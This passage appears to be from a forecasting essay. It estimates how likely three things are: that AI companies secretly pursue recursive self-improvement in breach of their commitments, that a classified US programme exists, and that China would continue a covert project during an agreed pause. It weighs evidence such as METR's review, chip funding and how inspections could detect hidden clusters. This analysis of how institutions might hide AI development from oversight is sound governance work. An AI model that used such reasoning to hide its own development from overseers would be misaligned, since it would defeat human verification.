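No base rate exists for this. The starting probability should be fairly low, because the policies forbid little and the companies can rewrite them openly. About 5% for at least one of the three is defensible, though someone more pessimistic about corporate behaviour could reasonably say 15%.

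Competition raises the probability that a company would secretly pursue recursive self-improvement despite its commitments. So does the growing use of unreleased models inside companies, because it gives them more to hide. Anthropic's public account of its acceleration was more confident than its private one, and the company dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute. Each of these is only weak evidence that Anthropic is hiding a breach, since ordinary commercial caution would also explain it.

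On the other side, Anthropic announced in November that it had crossed its own threshold, when it could have cited uncertain measurements to avoid doing so. METR spent eleven weeks with its data and criticised the company publicly, but did not report a covert breach. This lowers the probability for Anthropic a little, though METR was measuring the speed of research, not looking for hidden projects. Outsiders have published less about the inside of Google DeepMind, so the lack of reported breaches there is weaker evidence. Overall, the evidence leaves the probability roughly unchanged.

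A dated internal record would change the estimate most. Suppose investigators found a memo in which Anthropic's managers judged an internal model risky enough to start the company's 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis, followed by months of silence and a Risk Report that left the model out. An honest company would hardly ever produce such a sequence. If a company in breach were 50 times as likely to produce it, a probability of 5% would rise to a little over 70%, and the remaining doubt would be whether the memo was genuine and what it meant. If there is a breach, such records may well exist, because, as Scher notes, researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments.

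### A classified American programme

The claim that the US government runs a classified self-improvement programme can mean two very different things. The modest version is AI R&D automation in which an agency adapting a company's model on a closed network lets AI write some of the code for that work. This is more likely than not happening somewhere. The much bigger claim is that a classified effort is building frontier models that design their own successors. Neither activity would breach a commitment the United States is known to have made.

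One forecast is a rough guide to the bigger claim. In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five policy experts whether a project led by the US government would build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. On average, they put the chance at 34%. The chance that a secret project of this kind exists today should be a good deal lower, because the forecast was about who would lead a future project, which could be public.

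Funding for chips is the most suggestive recent evidence. OECD's *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a secret funding package to help agencies such as the NSA and CIA acquire advanced chips and infrastructure. Half of the $9 billion would buy 150,000 chips at $30,000 each, enough to run well over 10,000 research agents at once. The same chips could also run ordinary models over enormous quantities of intercepted messages, which intelligence agencies would want to do anyway.

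The same entry also contains evidence against a large existing programme. The package was a response to a critical chip shortage which, according to the entry, had forced the agencies to rely on Anthropic's models even though the government had officially blacklisted them as a security threat. Agencies with a comparable model of their own would have had little reason to do that. Assuming that the shortage must be a cover story would repeat the mistake made about Iraq.

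A probability of 5% to 10% for the bigger claim seems reasonable at present. The lack of any public sign of such a programme hardly lowers it, because outsiders would miss a classified programme inside an existing data centre. Further chip purchases should not raise it much either. It would rise most if a congressional committee confirmed a contract or budget document that funded large training runs and the use of AI agents to design the next model, because that would establish the purpose of the work, which chip purchases do not.

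### A Chinese project during an agreed pause

The third claim, that a Chinese state project would continue through an agreed pause, is a forecast about an agreement that does not exist. It also depends on Beijing having such a project or starting one, which people tend to overlook when they find it obvious that the project would continue. If there were a 50% chance that China would have a project and a 50% chance that it would then continue it, the claim would have a 25% chance of being true.

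The 15% to 40% range drawn from the arms control record is a reasonable starting point, even for a short pause. An assessor in Beijing should start from the same range when asking whether the United States would cheat.

Centralising chips would make secret recursive self-improvement more likely. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* expects China to gather scarce chips into clusters of 100,000 or more, so that at least one laboratory can come close to its American rivals. A state that already had such a cluster could keep it running with fewer people knowing than if it had to borrow chips from several companies. Starting a slowdown agreement late would also increase the risk. In the discussion of *additional research for plan a*, a list of open questions about the AI Futures Project's plan for a slowdown, one reply calls covert projects "much more worrying" if the agreement begins deep into an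 intelligence explosion.

Laws against the research would restrain a government less than a company. Scher guesses that making frontier AI research illegal would cut total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but a project the state itself ordered would be affected least.

China's apparent priorities make it less likely to pursue recursive self-improvement in secret. Chan (2026), in *China’s Campaign to Steal America’s AI Edge*, told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. China would also benefit from a pause that held, and cheating would put that benefit at risk. Astral Codex Ten points out that an enforced tie would suit China because it is behind.

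Forecasters disagree about whether cheating would be worthwhile. In its scenario, the AI Futures Project gives a covert Chinese project less than a 10% chance of staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win, and concludes that it would not be worth attempting. A reader objected that China would benefit anyway because the agreement would slow America down. That is a good reason to sign but not to cheat, since China would get the same benefit by complying and would lose it if inspectors found the project. Still, the forecasters' conclusion is too quick, because a 10% chance of decisive power could tempt a leader who expected only mild penalties. The figure also estimates the covert project's chance of success, not the chance that China would try.

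An estimate anywhere from 10% to 40% is defensible, and the terms of the agreement would do more to narrow it than further argument about China's intentions. Finding an undeclared, state-controlled cluster of around 100,000 chips still running after the pause had begun would raise the estimate most. If the agreement required both sides to declare every large cluster, this would show that China had broken that rule, whatever the chips were computing. Inspectors would still have to find out whether the cluster was doing forbidden AI research or some other secret work.
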